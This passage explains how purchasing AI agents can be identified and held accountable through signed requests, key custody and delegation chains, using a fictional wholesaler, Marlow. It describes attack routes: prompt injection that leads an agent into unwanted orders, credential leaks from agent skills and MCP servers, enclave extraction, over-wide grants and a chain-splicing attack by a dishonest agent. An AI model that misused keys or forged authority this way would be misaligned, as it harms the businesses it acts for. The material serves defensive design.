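Web Bot Auth is the IETF working group behind the Signature-Agent header. Under its draft, the company providing a bot or agent signs each request. The signature covers at least the request's destination and the address where the company publishes its keys. The aim is only to let a website recognise a returning visitor. The website recognises the address rather than the key, so the company can replace its keys without losing its history with the site.

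Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Nothing in the protocol prevents an operator from abandoning one address and setting up another. In their August draft, they prohibited tying a signing key to a specific person. In the September version, they replaced this ban with a privacy warning and suggested using keys that represent a role or a company. Marlow could comply easily, but a seller would still need a certificate or a contract to connect the address with a company it could bill.

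The draft is still some way from being a standard. The IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026. Its authors work at Google and at Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's gateways. The August version lists 11 client programs that can sign requests and three server programs that can check them. Most of these, including two of the three server programs, follow an older draft. The Signature-Agent header has changed format since then, and some deployments still send the old form. The list does not show how much traffic carries signatures.

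Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and introduced in October 2025, applies the same technique to shopping. The shopping agent signs its requests to a merchant. The signature covers the merchant's host name, the path, a nonce, a short validity period and a tag that distinguishes browsing from paying. The request body contains details about the customer and the payment as separately signed objects. Visa vets the agents that take part, which gives merchants a reason to trust their keys. With Web Bot Auth, merchants have to find that reason elsewhere. Visa has published the specification and sample code, but the protocol is not an IETF standard and remains Visa's own. A merchant benefits only if it checks the signatures or pays a gateway provider to check them.

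In the Agent2Agent protocol, the signature covers a description of the agent. Google launched the protocol in April 2025 for communication between agents and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Each agent publishes an "agent card" listing its name, provider, address, abilities and accepted methods of authentication. Version 0.3, from July 2025, allows the publisher to sign the card but does not require it. If the freight firm signs its booking agent's card, Marlow's agent can detect whether somebody has replaced the address with a fraudster's. The signature does not cover bookings, so evidence of a particular booking has to come from the authentication the two agents use for their messages.

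### What a successful check supports

If the chair order passes all of the seller's checks, the seller can conclude that a holder of this key signed the signature base and, through the fingerprint, the body, and that neither has changed since. Backman and colleagues also limit the claim to the parts of the message that the sender signed. A header that isn't on the list of signed parts could have changed on the way without affecting the result.

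The check lets the seller rebut one objection Marlow could raise in a dispute, that the seller's log is wrong. If the seller has kept the body, the headers and the public key, a third party can repeat the calculation, which will fail if someone edited the amount after the request was signed. Marlow can still object that someone else had the key, because the calculation gives the same result whether the holder is the purchasing agent, the platform that hosts it, an employee with access to the server or a thief.

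## Who holds the key and who can use it

An order that nobody at Marlow wanted can carry Marlow's valid signature if someone copied the signing key, or if someone got the software around the key to sign a bad order without copying it. A thief with a copy can sign anything, from anywhere, until sellers stop accepting the key. An attacker who misleads the purchasing agent can get only the signatures that Marlow's own system will produce, and only while that system is running.

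Key custody means who or what stores a key, and who can trigger signing with it. Good hardware makes a key very difficult to copy but does little to prevent misuse, because it is designed to produce signatures when a program requests them.

### A key in the agent's own files

The simplest arrangement is to keep the key in a file on the agent's server, which the agent's code reads whenever it needs to sign. Other programs running under the same user account can usually read the file too. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes this problem with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools, often left credentials in plain text at predictable locations. Malware, other users of a shared machine, or an outsider exploiting a flaw in an unrelated program could find them there,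 and backup software might copy them to the cloud.

Measurements suggest this is still normal practice. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, and Ganesan reports that 2,117 of them were valid. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. But it plausibly attributes the count to MCP server documentation, which often tells people to put credentials in those files.

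A credential can also end up in the model's context, the text the model is working on. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 17,022 agent "skills", downloadable packages of instructions and code, from a marketplace of 170,226. The researchers searched the code for secrets and ran suspicious skills in a sandbox with dummy credentials. They found that 520 skills (3.1%) leaked credentials, including 83 built to do so. Among the accidental flaws, 73.5% came from debugging output. A developer prints a credential while testing, the agent's software passes all printed output to the model, and anyone who can talk to the model may then be able to get it to repeat the credential.

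*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) found a higher figure for a broader problem, with 1,317 of 10,655 MCP servers (12.4%) at risk of leaking private information, including tokens and API keys. It looked for code paths that could leak data, so the figure does not show how many servers had actually leaked any.

These studies mostly counted API keys and tokens, which are more exposed than signing keys, but a signing key stored in a file is as easy to steal as a password stored in a file. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The code used AI tools already installed on those machines to help find them.

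If Marlow keeps its key in a file, it can deny having signed any particular order, and the signature will not prove it wrong. Marlow cannot prove its denial either. This gives a dishonest operator a reason to be careless, since a buyer who regrets an order can point out how many people could read the file. (Whether that excuse would work in court is a separate question.)

### A signing service that applies rules

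Marlow could instead give the key to a separate program and have the agent ask that program for each signature. For the chair order, this would work as follows:

1. The agent sends the complete order to the signing service.
2. The service reads the seller's name and the amount, and compares them with Marlow's rules.
3. If the order passes, the service signs it and adds 4,800 euros to the week's total.
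4. The service returns either the signature or a refusal.

If a planted instruction leads the agent to order 50,000 euros' worth of chairs, the service refuses to sign at step 2. It signs the 4,800-euro order even if the order is unwanted, because the rules don't distinguish it from a legitimate one.

The service can also enforce the weekly limit, because every order passes through it. An attacker in control of the agent could still make 19,200 euros of unwanted purchases every week until somebody noticed. If Marlow ran two copies of the service for reliability and each kept its own total, the attacker could spend 38,400 euros a week.

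The service has to receive the order itself. If the agent sent only the order's fingerprint, the service could not distinguish an order for 4,800 euros from one for 50,000. The service also has to interpret the order the way the seller will. Suppose the agent asks for 400 chairs but enters 4,800 euros as the total. A rule that checks only the total would approve the order, and a seller that bills from its own price list would charge 48,000 euros. Marlow's service should therefore accept only a fixed format and check the quantity and price as well as the total.

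Ganesan has designed a signing service specifically for agents, but nobody has fully implemented it. It treats the model and every program the model starts as untrusted. The software that launches the agent reads each request's destination from the live network connection, so the model cannot supply a false one. The service keeps a different key for each destination. If a fake furniture shop fools the agent, the service has no key for signing an order to that shop. Ganesan concedes that someone could still trick the agent into placing an unwanted order with an approved seller.

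The design also provides for human approval, which Marlow could require for, say, every order above 1,000 euros. The service would send a summary to an employee's phone, and the employee would approve the order with a passkey, the kind of key that now replaces passwords on many websites. Nobody can reuse that approval for another order. The signed data has one flag for an action within the agent's permissions and another for an action that a person has approved. If the second flag is set and the employee's own signature is attached, Marlow would have difficulty claiming that nobody there was asked about the chairs.

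The protection a signing service gives depends on its rules. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found one system that cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero by checking every action against a strict policy before allowing it. But every enforcement mechanism in the survey relied on the policy's writer being honest, and none dealt with mistakes in the policy. Another surveyed paper tested 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Marlow would probably do better to list what it permits. Even then, an administrator who can edit the rules, for example by changing 5,000 to 50,000, can get almost anything signed.

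Other programs on the same machine might also request signatures. Ganesan's service would accept requests only from programs it had started. This check is weaker on operating systems that cannot reliably show which program started another.

With this arrangement, Marlow can truthfully say that no employee chose the 4,800-euro order, but it can no longer easily deny that its system signed the order unless it can point to a break-in at the service. The service's administrators cannot prove that they did not sign it themselves.

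### A key in a hardware security module

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that generates a key internally, signs on request, and is designed to prevent anyone from reading the key out. Cloud companies rent them by the hour. With an HSM, an intruder who takes over Marlow's server can't copy the key but can use it to sign for as long as the break-in lasts.

An HSM often receives only a fingerprint of the order and returns a signature, so it can't distinguish the 50,000-euro order from the 4,800-euro one. A program also needs a password or token before the HSM will sign for it, and if Marlow leaves that token in a configuration file, anyone who finds it may be able to get signatures too. It therefore makes sense to combine the two arrangements by keeping the key in the HSM and allowing only a signing service to use it.

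Some HSMs can certify that a particular key was generated inside them and cannot leave. Such a statement gives a seller good evidence against a claim that somebody copied Marlow's key. Marlow could still say that an intruder or a disgruntled employee used the key in place, and the dispute would then be about who had access that morning.

Ganesan adds a way to detect copies of the key in case the hardware fails. Every signature contains a number that must be higher than the last. If a seller has accepted number 57 from Marlow and then receives another 57, it assumes that two copies of the key are in use and stops accepting the key. The seller does not learn which of the two orders was genuine.

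### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and 503 related individuals. Investigators linked the group, known as Storm-0558, to the Chinese government. It took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. The group forged the tokens that Microsoft's email service uses to confirm that a user has logged in. The signatures on these tokens were valid because the group made them with a key Microsoft had created in 2016.

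The key should have given access only to consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it give access to business and government accounts as well. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. That same year, it stopped replacing its consumer signing keys altogether because replacing them by hand had contributed to a major outage. It had no system to warn anyone that old keys were still active.

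Microsoft learned of the theft because the State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes, using a log available only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who had stolen the key at its creation to an enemy with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer writes when a program fails. It had found no crash dump containing the key, but took six months to correct the statement. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

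The case shows that a signature alone does little to help a key's owner prove it did not sign something. Microsoft did establish that its own systems had not issued the tokens, but only after an outsider raised the alarm. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies record every token they issue and compare incoming tokens with that record, as Google already did. A forged token would then be rejected even if its signature was valid. This works when the same company issues and checks the tokens, but not when an outside service checks them. A seller has this problem because it cannot look up Marlow's list of signed orders.

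The board also recommended storing keys in isolated systems such as HSMs, using separate keys for different customers, and logging every access to a private key. It said companies should keep these logs for at least two years after the key expires. It judged that each technical measure on its list would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion, but accepted that traditional HSMs may not handle the largest workloads.

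The board blamed Microsoft for an intrusion that it considered preventable and for a security culture that it called inadequate, though nobody suggested that Microsoft had read the State Department's email. So a valid signature made by a thief can still lead to somebody who deserves blame for looking after the key badly. At Marlow, answering for the order means paying 4,800 euros for chairs, while answering for poor custody of the key might mean compensating every seller that the thief defrauded.

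According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company moved its token-signing keys into hardware security modules (HSMs) and other hardware-backed protection in 2024 and now replaces them automatically. It then moved the consumer signing service onto confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory so the rest of the computer can't read it. By its November 2025 report, Microsoft had done the same for about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts.

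### A protected enclave with attestation

Confidential virtual machines are one kind of enclave, an area of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else running there, including the operating system. Marlow could run its signing service inside one. The processor can then produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software the enclave contains:

1. Marlow loads the signing service, with its 5,000-euro rule, into the enclave.
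2. The processor computes a fingerprint of that software.
3. The service generates its signing key inside the enclave.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the new public key, using an attestation key that the chip maker has certified.
5. The seller checks the statement and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

An HSM can show that a key is hard to copy, and an attestation can also show that only a program containing the 5,000-euro rule can use it. Marlow's administrators could not raise the limit undetected, because the changed program would have a different fingerprint. In Ganesan's cloud version, an altered machine never receives the keys.

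The seller still needs to know which program the fingerprint identifies. Somebody has to publish the program, read it and confirm that it produces that fingerprint, which a furniture seller is unlikely to do for one customer. An attestation also covers only the software as loaded, not what it later reads. A planted instruction on a product page leaves the fingerprint unchanged, so the enclave would sign the unwanted 4,800-euro order and the attestation would still be correct. Otsuka and colleagues also note that unless identity is tied to hardware, nobody can enforce that an agent is the only copy, because anyone with the model's files can run another.

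In October 2025, researchers published an attack on enclaves from both major makers of server processors. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) observed the traffic between processor and memory using equipment that cost less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. On Intel machines that passed every check as fully up to date, the researchers extracted the key that attestations depend on, which let them produce valid attestations for software running with no protection. On AMD machines, they recovered signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine.

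For Marlow's sellers, the Intel result would mean that a perfect attestation might describe a program that isn't running, and the AMD result would mean that someone could copy the signing key. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation, because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) replies that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access.

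Who is right depends on whom the enclave is meant to keep out. If Marlow rents a machine in a well-guarded data centre and worries about hackers on the internet, AMD's position is reasonable, since few hackers can get into the building. But if the machine is in Marlow's own office and the attestation is supposed to convince sellers that Marlow cannot bypass its spending limit, then the party the sellers are guarding against has physical access to the machine. Chuang and colleagues found several deployments with this weakness, including one that handled millions of dollars a month. Since the disclosure, some operators have started checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. That helps, but sellers then have to trust the cloud company, and enclaves were partly meant to remove the need for that trust.

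As long as the enclave is secure, the cloud host can truthfully say that it did not sign the order and could not have. *TEE.fail* shows that this claim depends on nobody with access to the building having tampered with the machine, which a seller cannot check from the signature.

### A key split among several parties

Marlow can also divide the key so that no single machine ever holds all of it. In a two-of-three scheme, any two parties can sign together and one alone cannot. The underlying idea is that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the signing key is the number 7. Marlow picks a random number, 4, and computes 7 + 4x for x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives three shares: 11, 15 and 19. The holders of the first two can recover the key, because 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. The holder of 11 alone learns nothing, since every possible key would give 11 with some choice of random number. (Real schemes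 use enormous numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a large prime.)

The parties can sign without reassembling the key. In one common kind of signature, part of the result has the form k + e × sk, where sk is the signing key, k is a random number used once, and e depends on the message. If the key is 7 and the parties' shares are 22 and −15, the first party computes k₁ + 22e and the second computes k₂ − 15e. The sum is (k₁ + k₂) + 7e, which is what the whole key would have produced. The seller checks one ordinary signature against one public key.

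Suppose the holders are Marlow's purchasing system, an outside signing company and Marlow's finance director, who keeps a share for emergencies. A thief would have to steal shares from two of the three. This is a strong defence against copying, provided nobody ever had the complete key. If one computer generated the key and handed out the shares, it could have kept a copy. The holders can avoid this by generating their shares jointly.

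Splitting the key does not prevent misuse on its own. If the signing company approves whatever the purchasing system sends, the order for unwanted chairs still goes through. The company has to apply its own checks, such as a limit that Marlow's administrators cannot change. In a two-of-three scheme, the purchasing system and the finance director can bypass even that limit by signing without the company. To make the limit binding, Marlow would have to require the company's share for every signature, and it then could not order anything while the company's servers were down.

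No holder can sign alone, but the finished signature looks the same whichever two took part, so the finance director cannot use it to prove that she was not involved. If that matters, the parties can attach separate signatures in their own names so that the seller can see exactly who approved the order.

### Operator, developer or cloud host

None of these arrangements determines whose service, HSM or enclave is used. The table compares the three most likely custodians, assuming each can use the key without the others' permission.

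| Custodian | Who could have signed the chair order | What Marlow can say in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow | Marlow's software or staff, or an intruder | That somebody broke in |
| The developer | The developer's software or staff, Marlow's agent, or an intruder at either | That the developer signed it, by mistake or otherwise |
| The cloud host | The host's software or staff, Marlow's agent, or an intruder at either | That the host signed it, or let another customer do so |

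The seller has the strongest claim when the operator holds the key, because Marlow then has the fewest other people to blame. In its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST's request for views, SpruceID argued that the organisation owning an agent should manage its keys centrally, with human oversight and in security modules that have passed a US government standard. SpruceID sells identity software for such uses, but its argument does not depend on that. But a wholesaler is probably worse at protecting keys than a large technology company, and each break-in makes Marlow's denials more believable.

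Letting the developer hold the key is convenient, since the developer already runs the model, but it creates a conflict of interest. Marlow may well want to argue that the model malfunctioned, while the developer would have an interest in showing that Marlow's instructions were at fault. The developer would also control the model, the key and perhaps the only records of what happened.

Cloud hosts can usually afford the best security, but they are also attractive targets because one break-in may expose thousands of customers. The Microsoft case shows how much access a single key can give. Separate keys for each customer limit the damage, though the type of key also matters. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that Oracle's cloud requires each customer to have its own public and private key pair for signing requests. Amazon's standard scheme gives customers their own keys too, but it relies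 on a secret that Amazon's systems also hold, so the signatures would be weak evidence in a dispute with Amazon over who sent a request.

Marlow could combine these options by running its own signing service, renting an HSM from the host, and using a contract that bars the host's staff from using the key and requires the host to hand over its access logs in a dispute. The furniture seller could not learn this from an ordinary certificate, which typically names Marlow but not who else can use the key. Ganesan proposes that each signature include a protection level from 0, for a key held in ordinary software, to 3, for an enclave that also isolates the agent. A seller could then insist on level 2, which means dedicated secure hardware, before delivering on credit. The seller still could not tell from the level whether that hardware belonged to Marlow, the developer or the host.

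## Passing authority from one agent to another

Marlow's purchasing agent has ordered 40 chairs and needs a lorry to collect them. It hands the job to the freight firm's booking agent, which books the lorry with a haulier. The request to charge Marlow 780 euros comes from an agent that Marlow does not run, so the haulier has to decide whether Marlow agreed to the charge.

The purchasing agent could give the booking agent a copy of Marlow's signing key. The haulier would then accept the booking, but the freight firm could also sign orders for chairs in Marlow's name, and no signature would show which agent had made it. In most designs, the purchasing agent instead passes on a limited grant of authority. The sequence of grants from Marlow to the agent that acts is called a delegation chain.

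### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for one party to use another's rights. With impersonation, the booking agent gets a token that names only Marlow Supplies, and the haulier cannot tell that it is dealing with anyone else. With delegation, the token names both Marlow, whose rights are being used, and the booking agent using them. If the agent books a refrigerated lorry for office chairs, the haulier's log shows only Marlow's name under impersonation, but under delegation it also shows which agent made the booking.

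Even with impersonation, the issuer can restrict the token to one task, a few minutes or a single use. The issuer may also record who asked for the token, but the haulier cannot see that record and needs the issuer's help to trace the booking. A seller is in a similar position when a hosting platform signs for all its customers with one key.

### Token exchange

The specification by Jones and colleagues, RFC 8693, is the IETF standard for trading one token for another. In the freight booking it works as follows:

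1. The purchasing agent sends the booking agent a token that names Marlow and permits transport bookings.
2. The booking agent sends a token issuer two things: the token it received, which shows whom the request is for, and a token of its own, which shows who is asking.
3. The issuer checks both tokens and decides, under its own policy, whether to allow the exchange.
4. If it does, it returns a new token for use at the haulier, with the names of both agents in it.

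The main contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.example",
  "aud": "https://haulier.example",
  "sub": "marlow-supplies",
  "scope": "book-transport",
  "act": {
    "sub": "freight-booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "marlow-purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The "act" (actor) entry identifies the agent now acting for Marlow, and the entry nested inside it identifies the previous agent. In a longer chain, the earliest agent is the most deeply nested. The booking agent can leave out its own token in step 2, but the issuer can then produce only an impersonation token. A developer who does the minimum therefore gets a record that names only Marlow.

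The standard lets the haulier consider only the token's top-level contents and the current actor when deciding whether to accept the booking. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and exclude them from access decisions. Suppose the haulier learned last week that somebody had hijacked Marlow's purchasing agent. It could see that agent's name in the token, but under the standard it could not refuse the booking for that reason.

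The nested names also don't show the limits on each agent's authority. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that a service sees only the final permissions and cannot verify whether an agent along the way narrowed or expanded them. If Marlow allowed 800 euros per booking and the new token allows 8,000, the haulier has no record of the original limit to compare it with. Security engineers use "attenuation" for the rule that each grant may narrow authority but never widen it. In plain token exchange, attenuation depends on the issuer's policy. The issuer also writes the whole chain, without signatures from the agents that pass authority on.

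The new token's expiry date can also differ from that of the token it came from, and cancelling Marlow's original token does not automatically cancel the one at the haulier.

### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token whose permissions any holder can restrict without asking the issuer, and later holders cannot remove those restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues introduced the design in 2014. It uses HMAC, a function that computes a short fingerprint from a secret key and a message. Nobody can feasibly compute the fingerprint without the key or recover the key from the fingerprint.

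Suppose the haulier issues Marlow a macaroon for its account, using a secret key K that the haulier never shares:

1. The haulier computes s₀ = HMAC(K, id), where id is "Marlow, account 412", and gives Marlow id and s₀.
2. Marlow adds the restriction r₁, "at most 800 euros per booking". It computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, r₁) and gives the purchasing agent id, r₁ and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The purchasing agent adds r₂, "Thursday only". It computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, r₂) and gives the booking agent id, r₁, r₂ and s₂, but not s₁.
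4. The booking agent sends all of this to the haulier with its booking. The haulier starts from K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the booking meets both restrictions.

In general, sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, rᵢ), so each fingerprint serves as the secret key for the next.

If the booking agent wants a lorry on Friday, it might delete r₂. The haulier would then calculate s₁ and expect the agent to have sent it. The agent has only s₂, and to get s₁ from that it would have to recover an HMAC key from its output. Changing "Thursday" to "Friday" fails too, because the agent would need s₁ to compute the new fingerprint. The agent can add "at most 50,000 euros", but the haulier will still enforce the limit of 800.

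This protection fails if an earlier fingerprint leaks. If the purchasing agent writes s₁ to a log, anyone who reads the log can book a lorry for Friday.

Macaroons also make poor evidence, because checking one requires knowing K, which is enough to make one. The haulier could therefore invent a macaroon with a limit of 8,000 euros, and Marlow could not prove to a court that it had set the limit at 800. The token lists the restrictions but not who added them. It is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it within its limits. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) deals with theft by putting the agent's public key in the identifier and requiring the agent to sign each request.

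### Chains that strangers can check

Public-key versions replace the shared secret with signatures. Marlow signs a grant that names the purchasing agent's public key. The purchasing agent signs a narrower grant that names the booking agent's public key, and the booking agent signs the booking. A haulier that has Marlow's public key can check each signature in the chain without sharing a secret with anyone or contacting an issuer. Marlow could also use its signed grant to show a court the limit it set.

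Several token formats work roughly like this, including UCAN, ZCAP-LD and AIP, which builds on the Biscuit format. The checker in NostrAgent, Larsen and Moghaddam's prototype, applies seven tests to each grant in the chain. The permitted capabilities, resources and actions must each fall within those of the parent grant. The chain must not exceed its maximum length, and no grant may outlast its parent. The recipient of one grant must be the signer of the next, and the chain must not loop.

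The holder of one of these grants can sign a new grant that gives more authority than it received, which a macaroon does not allow. If the purchasing agent may spend 800 euros and grants the booking agent 8,000, the signature is valid, and a verifier can detect the excess only by comparing the two grants. A haulier whose software checks the signatures but does not compare the grants would accept the 8,000-euro grant.

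Larsen and Moghaddam disclose a subtler gap in their own design. A grant with an empty list of resources places no restriction on them, and the checker compares each grant only with the one directly above. Suppose Marlow limits the purchasing agent to its Rotterdam depot. The purchasing agent leaves the list empty in its grant to the booking agent, which then grants a third agent access to the Hamburg depot. The checker accepts every grant, even though the last one violates the Rotterdam restriction. The prototype prevents this for capabilities by rejecting empty capability lists, but it allows empty lists of resources and actions because they make the first grant easier to write.

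Checking a chain takes very little time. On an Apple computer, the prototype verified one grant in a median of 15.5 microseconds and a chain of four in 62. Each restriction on a macaroon added about 4.2 microseconds. At 100 requests a second, checking four-grant chains would take about 6 milliseconds of processor time per second. These figures exclude the time to fetch the grants over a network, and Larsen and Moghaddam did not run the same tests on other systems. They also scored NostrAgent and nine other approaches on seven criteria, and gave only NostrAgent full marks on six of them. They had chosen the criteria to match the gaps they set out to fill. They concede that AIP's policy language can express conditions that theirs cannot.

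Attenuation guarantees that a grant is no wider than its parent, but the grant may still be far wider than the job requires. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe CAPMAS, a system that selects permissions by their meaning and then issues macaroons. They note that this selection may depend on a model. If the model selects access to Marlow's entire transport account for the job of collecting chairs, the cryptography will enforce that grant just as it would a narrower one.

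### Two grants of 15,000 euros

Marlow's purchasing agent may spend 20,000 euros a week. It creates two sub-agents, one for furniture and one for stationery, and grants each 15,000 euros for the week. Each grant is narrower than the purchasing agent's own, so each passes every test of attenuation, but together they let the sub-agents spend 30,000 euros.

If B is the budget and b₁, b₂ and so on are the grants made from it, attenuation requires each bᵢ ≤ B. Keeping to the budget requires b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B, or at least that total spending stays within B. A seller looking at one chain can check the first condition but not the second, because the other grants are in chains the seller never sees. The excess can grow with each level of delegation. If the two sub-agents each grant 14,000 euros to two further agents, those four can spend 56,000 euros in total.

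The simplest remedy is to divide the money, for example by giving each sub-agent 10,000 euros. The sub-agents can then work without consulting anyone, but the purchasing agent has to keep a reliable record of what it has already granted, and the split may not match what each sub-agent needs. If furniture needs 12,000 euros and stationery only 3,000, the furniture agent runs out while the stationery agent has 7,000 euros left over.

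Otherwise, a signing service or payment company that sees every order has to keep a running total for both sub-agents. If Marlow uses its signing service for this, neither sub-agent can have a key of its own. Whoever keeps the total also has to check and update it in a single step. Suppose the sub-agents have spent 15,000 euros between them and each submits an order for 4,800 at the same moment. If the service reads the total for both orders before updating it, each order appears to bring the total to 19,800, so the service approves both and the real total reaches 24,600. If the service finishes one order before starting the next, it approves the first and refuses the second.

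Zhou and Zhang describe a research design, Bounded Agents, that tracks a session's history and budgets, and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee about combined behaviour holds only if the system admits requests one at a time and somebody has written adequate restrictions.

A shared total makes every order depend on a service that may be slow or unavailable. Delegation chains are often designed to avoid this kind of dependence. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) lists ten requirements for chains between companies. Two of them are that a recipient should be able to decide without contacting the originating company at that moment, and that it can verify that no grant exceeds the one before. None of the ten covers a total shared between branches, so a system could meet all of them and still let Marlow's two sub-agents spend 30,000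 euros.

Marlow could compromise by having the service release money in portions of 5,000 euros and count each portion as spent on release. A sub-agent could then work offline until its portion ran out. At most 10,000 euros would sit unused in the two portions, and the total could never exceed 20,000. However, the seller would need to know that a portion had not already gone to another seller, so somebody would still have to keep track of each one.

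### Splicing parts of different chains

The freight firm's booking agent works for many customers, so it handles tokens from many chains. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the IETF's OAuth mailing list in February 2026, describes how a dishonest agent in that position could fabricate a chain. Suppose a customs agent has only ever worked for another customer, Brandt. The booking agent gets hold of the customs agent's credential, perhaps from a shared log. It then sends Marlow's token to the issuer as the token to exchange, with the customs agent's credential as proof of who is asking. The issuer checks that both are valid and signs a new token that lists the customs agent as acting for Marlow, on a job that came through the booking agent.

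None of this happened, but the issuer's signature is genuine. RFC 8693 does not require the issuer to check that the two tokens belong to the same job. The resulting token might give the customs agent access to Marlow's shipments. It also puts the wrong name in the record, so if a shipment disappears, an investigator will start with the customs agent.

Under the standard, services are already not supposed to base access decisions on earlier actors. But the write-up argues that auditors will use the names anyway, and that a false history that blames the wrong party does harm even if no service relied on it to grant access. This seems right for any scheme meant to provide accountability. However, the argument is based on the text of the standard, and the write-up does not report an attack on a running system.

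RFC 8693 offers a partial defence through "may_act", an optional entry in a token that lists who may act for its subject. If Marlow's token listed only the booking agent, an issuer that enforced the entry would refuse the customs agent. But agents often discover which helpers they need only as they work, so nobody can list those helpers in advance. An issuer could also accept a token for exchange only from the party it is addressed to. However, Chiradeep (2026), who wrote up the attack, noted in replies on the mailing list that the dishonest agent could get around this by first asking the issuer for a version of Marlow's token addressed to the customs agent. The issuer would have to check that new grant against a policy as well.

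Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that the issuer has to decide whether an exchange is worth the risk, and that no single rule would fit every case. Chiradeep accepted this for complicated cases, but thought the standard should at least name the attack, because to his knowledge no mainstream issuer checks whether a chain is genuine. He also conceded that the real incident he had cited, a flaw in Microsoft's identity service, had a different cause.

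If the issuer has to approve every grant, each grant adds a round trip over the network, and all delegation stops if the issuer goes down. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, approving four grants takes 200 milliseconds, more than 3,000 times as long as verifying a four-grant chain in the NostrAgent prototype.

Signed chains make splicing harder, but only if each grant identifies its parent. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposed that a service check, among other things, that the recipient of each grant is the grantor of the next. This catches chains in which the names do not connect. But suppose the booking agent has legitimately granted a second haulier permission to carry Brandt's goods. Someone could place that grant below Marlow's, and the names would match, because the booking agent received Marlow's grant and made the haulier's. The splice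 fails if the haulier's grant contains a fingerprint of Brandt's original. Macaroons have this protection because every fingerprint depends on everything before it.

### Chains that cross company boundaries

Token exchange works most easily when everyone trusts the same issuer. Marlow, the freight firm and the haulier probably don't, so the haulier still has to confirm that Marlow's public keys really belong to Marlow. Reece notes that no protocol removes this first act of trust, but that the two companies need to do this only once if each new key is signed with the previous one.

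Marlow's purchasing agent should also check that the booking agent belongs to the freight firm before granting it any authority. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a claim, where a malicious agent could pose as the hospital and submit false claims.

The most advanced standards work in this area is an IETF working-group draft on "identity chaining". The agent asks its own company's issuer for a signed grant addressed to the other company's issuer. It presents the grant there and receives a token that works inside that company. It repeats the process at each further boundary. The IESG (2026), the steering group that approves IETF standards, asked for final comments by 11 May. On 20 August, Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) still described the standard as something to come. (Duende sells identity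 software and was considering whether to support it.)

Limits may be lost when a token passes from one organization to another, because an issuer can add, change or remove details when it converts the token. Liu and colleagues note that the identity-chaining draft does not define how to represent the converted details. Marlow's "at most 800 euros, Thursday only" could therefore become just "book transport" at the freight firm.

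Their own draft, from June 2026, would attach a signed record of each grant to the token. The record lists both agents, the time and the permissions granted. The issuer signs it, and the agent making the grant may sign it too. If both sign, neither can invent the record alone or easily deny it later. Without the agent's signature, the haulier again has only the issuer's word. The issuer can also pause the exchange and ask a person to approve it, for example when an agent delegates to another company's agent for the first time. The draft covers only chains that run in a single line, not those in which two branches lead to the same agent.

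*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), another draft published nine days later, lets companies choose who vouches for the chain of agents and how much of it each recipient sees. Either the issuer declares the sequence of agents, or each agent signs its own step. The haulier might see the whole sequence, a selected part or only the current agent. The freight firm may prefer to show very little, since a haulier that knew the firm's customers could approach them directly. But a haulier that wants to refuse bookings from a hijacked purchasing agent needs to see that the agent was involved.

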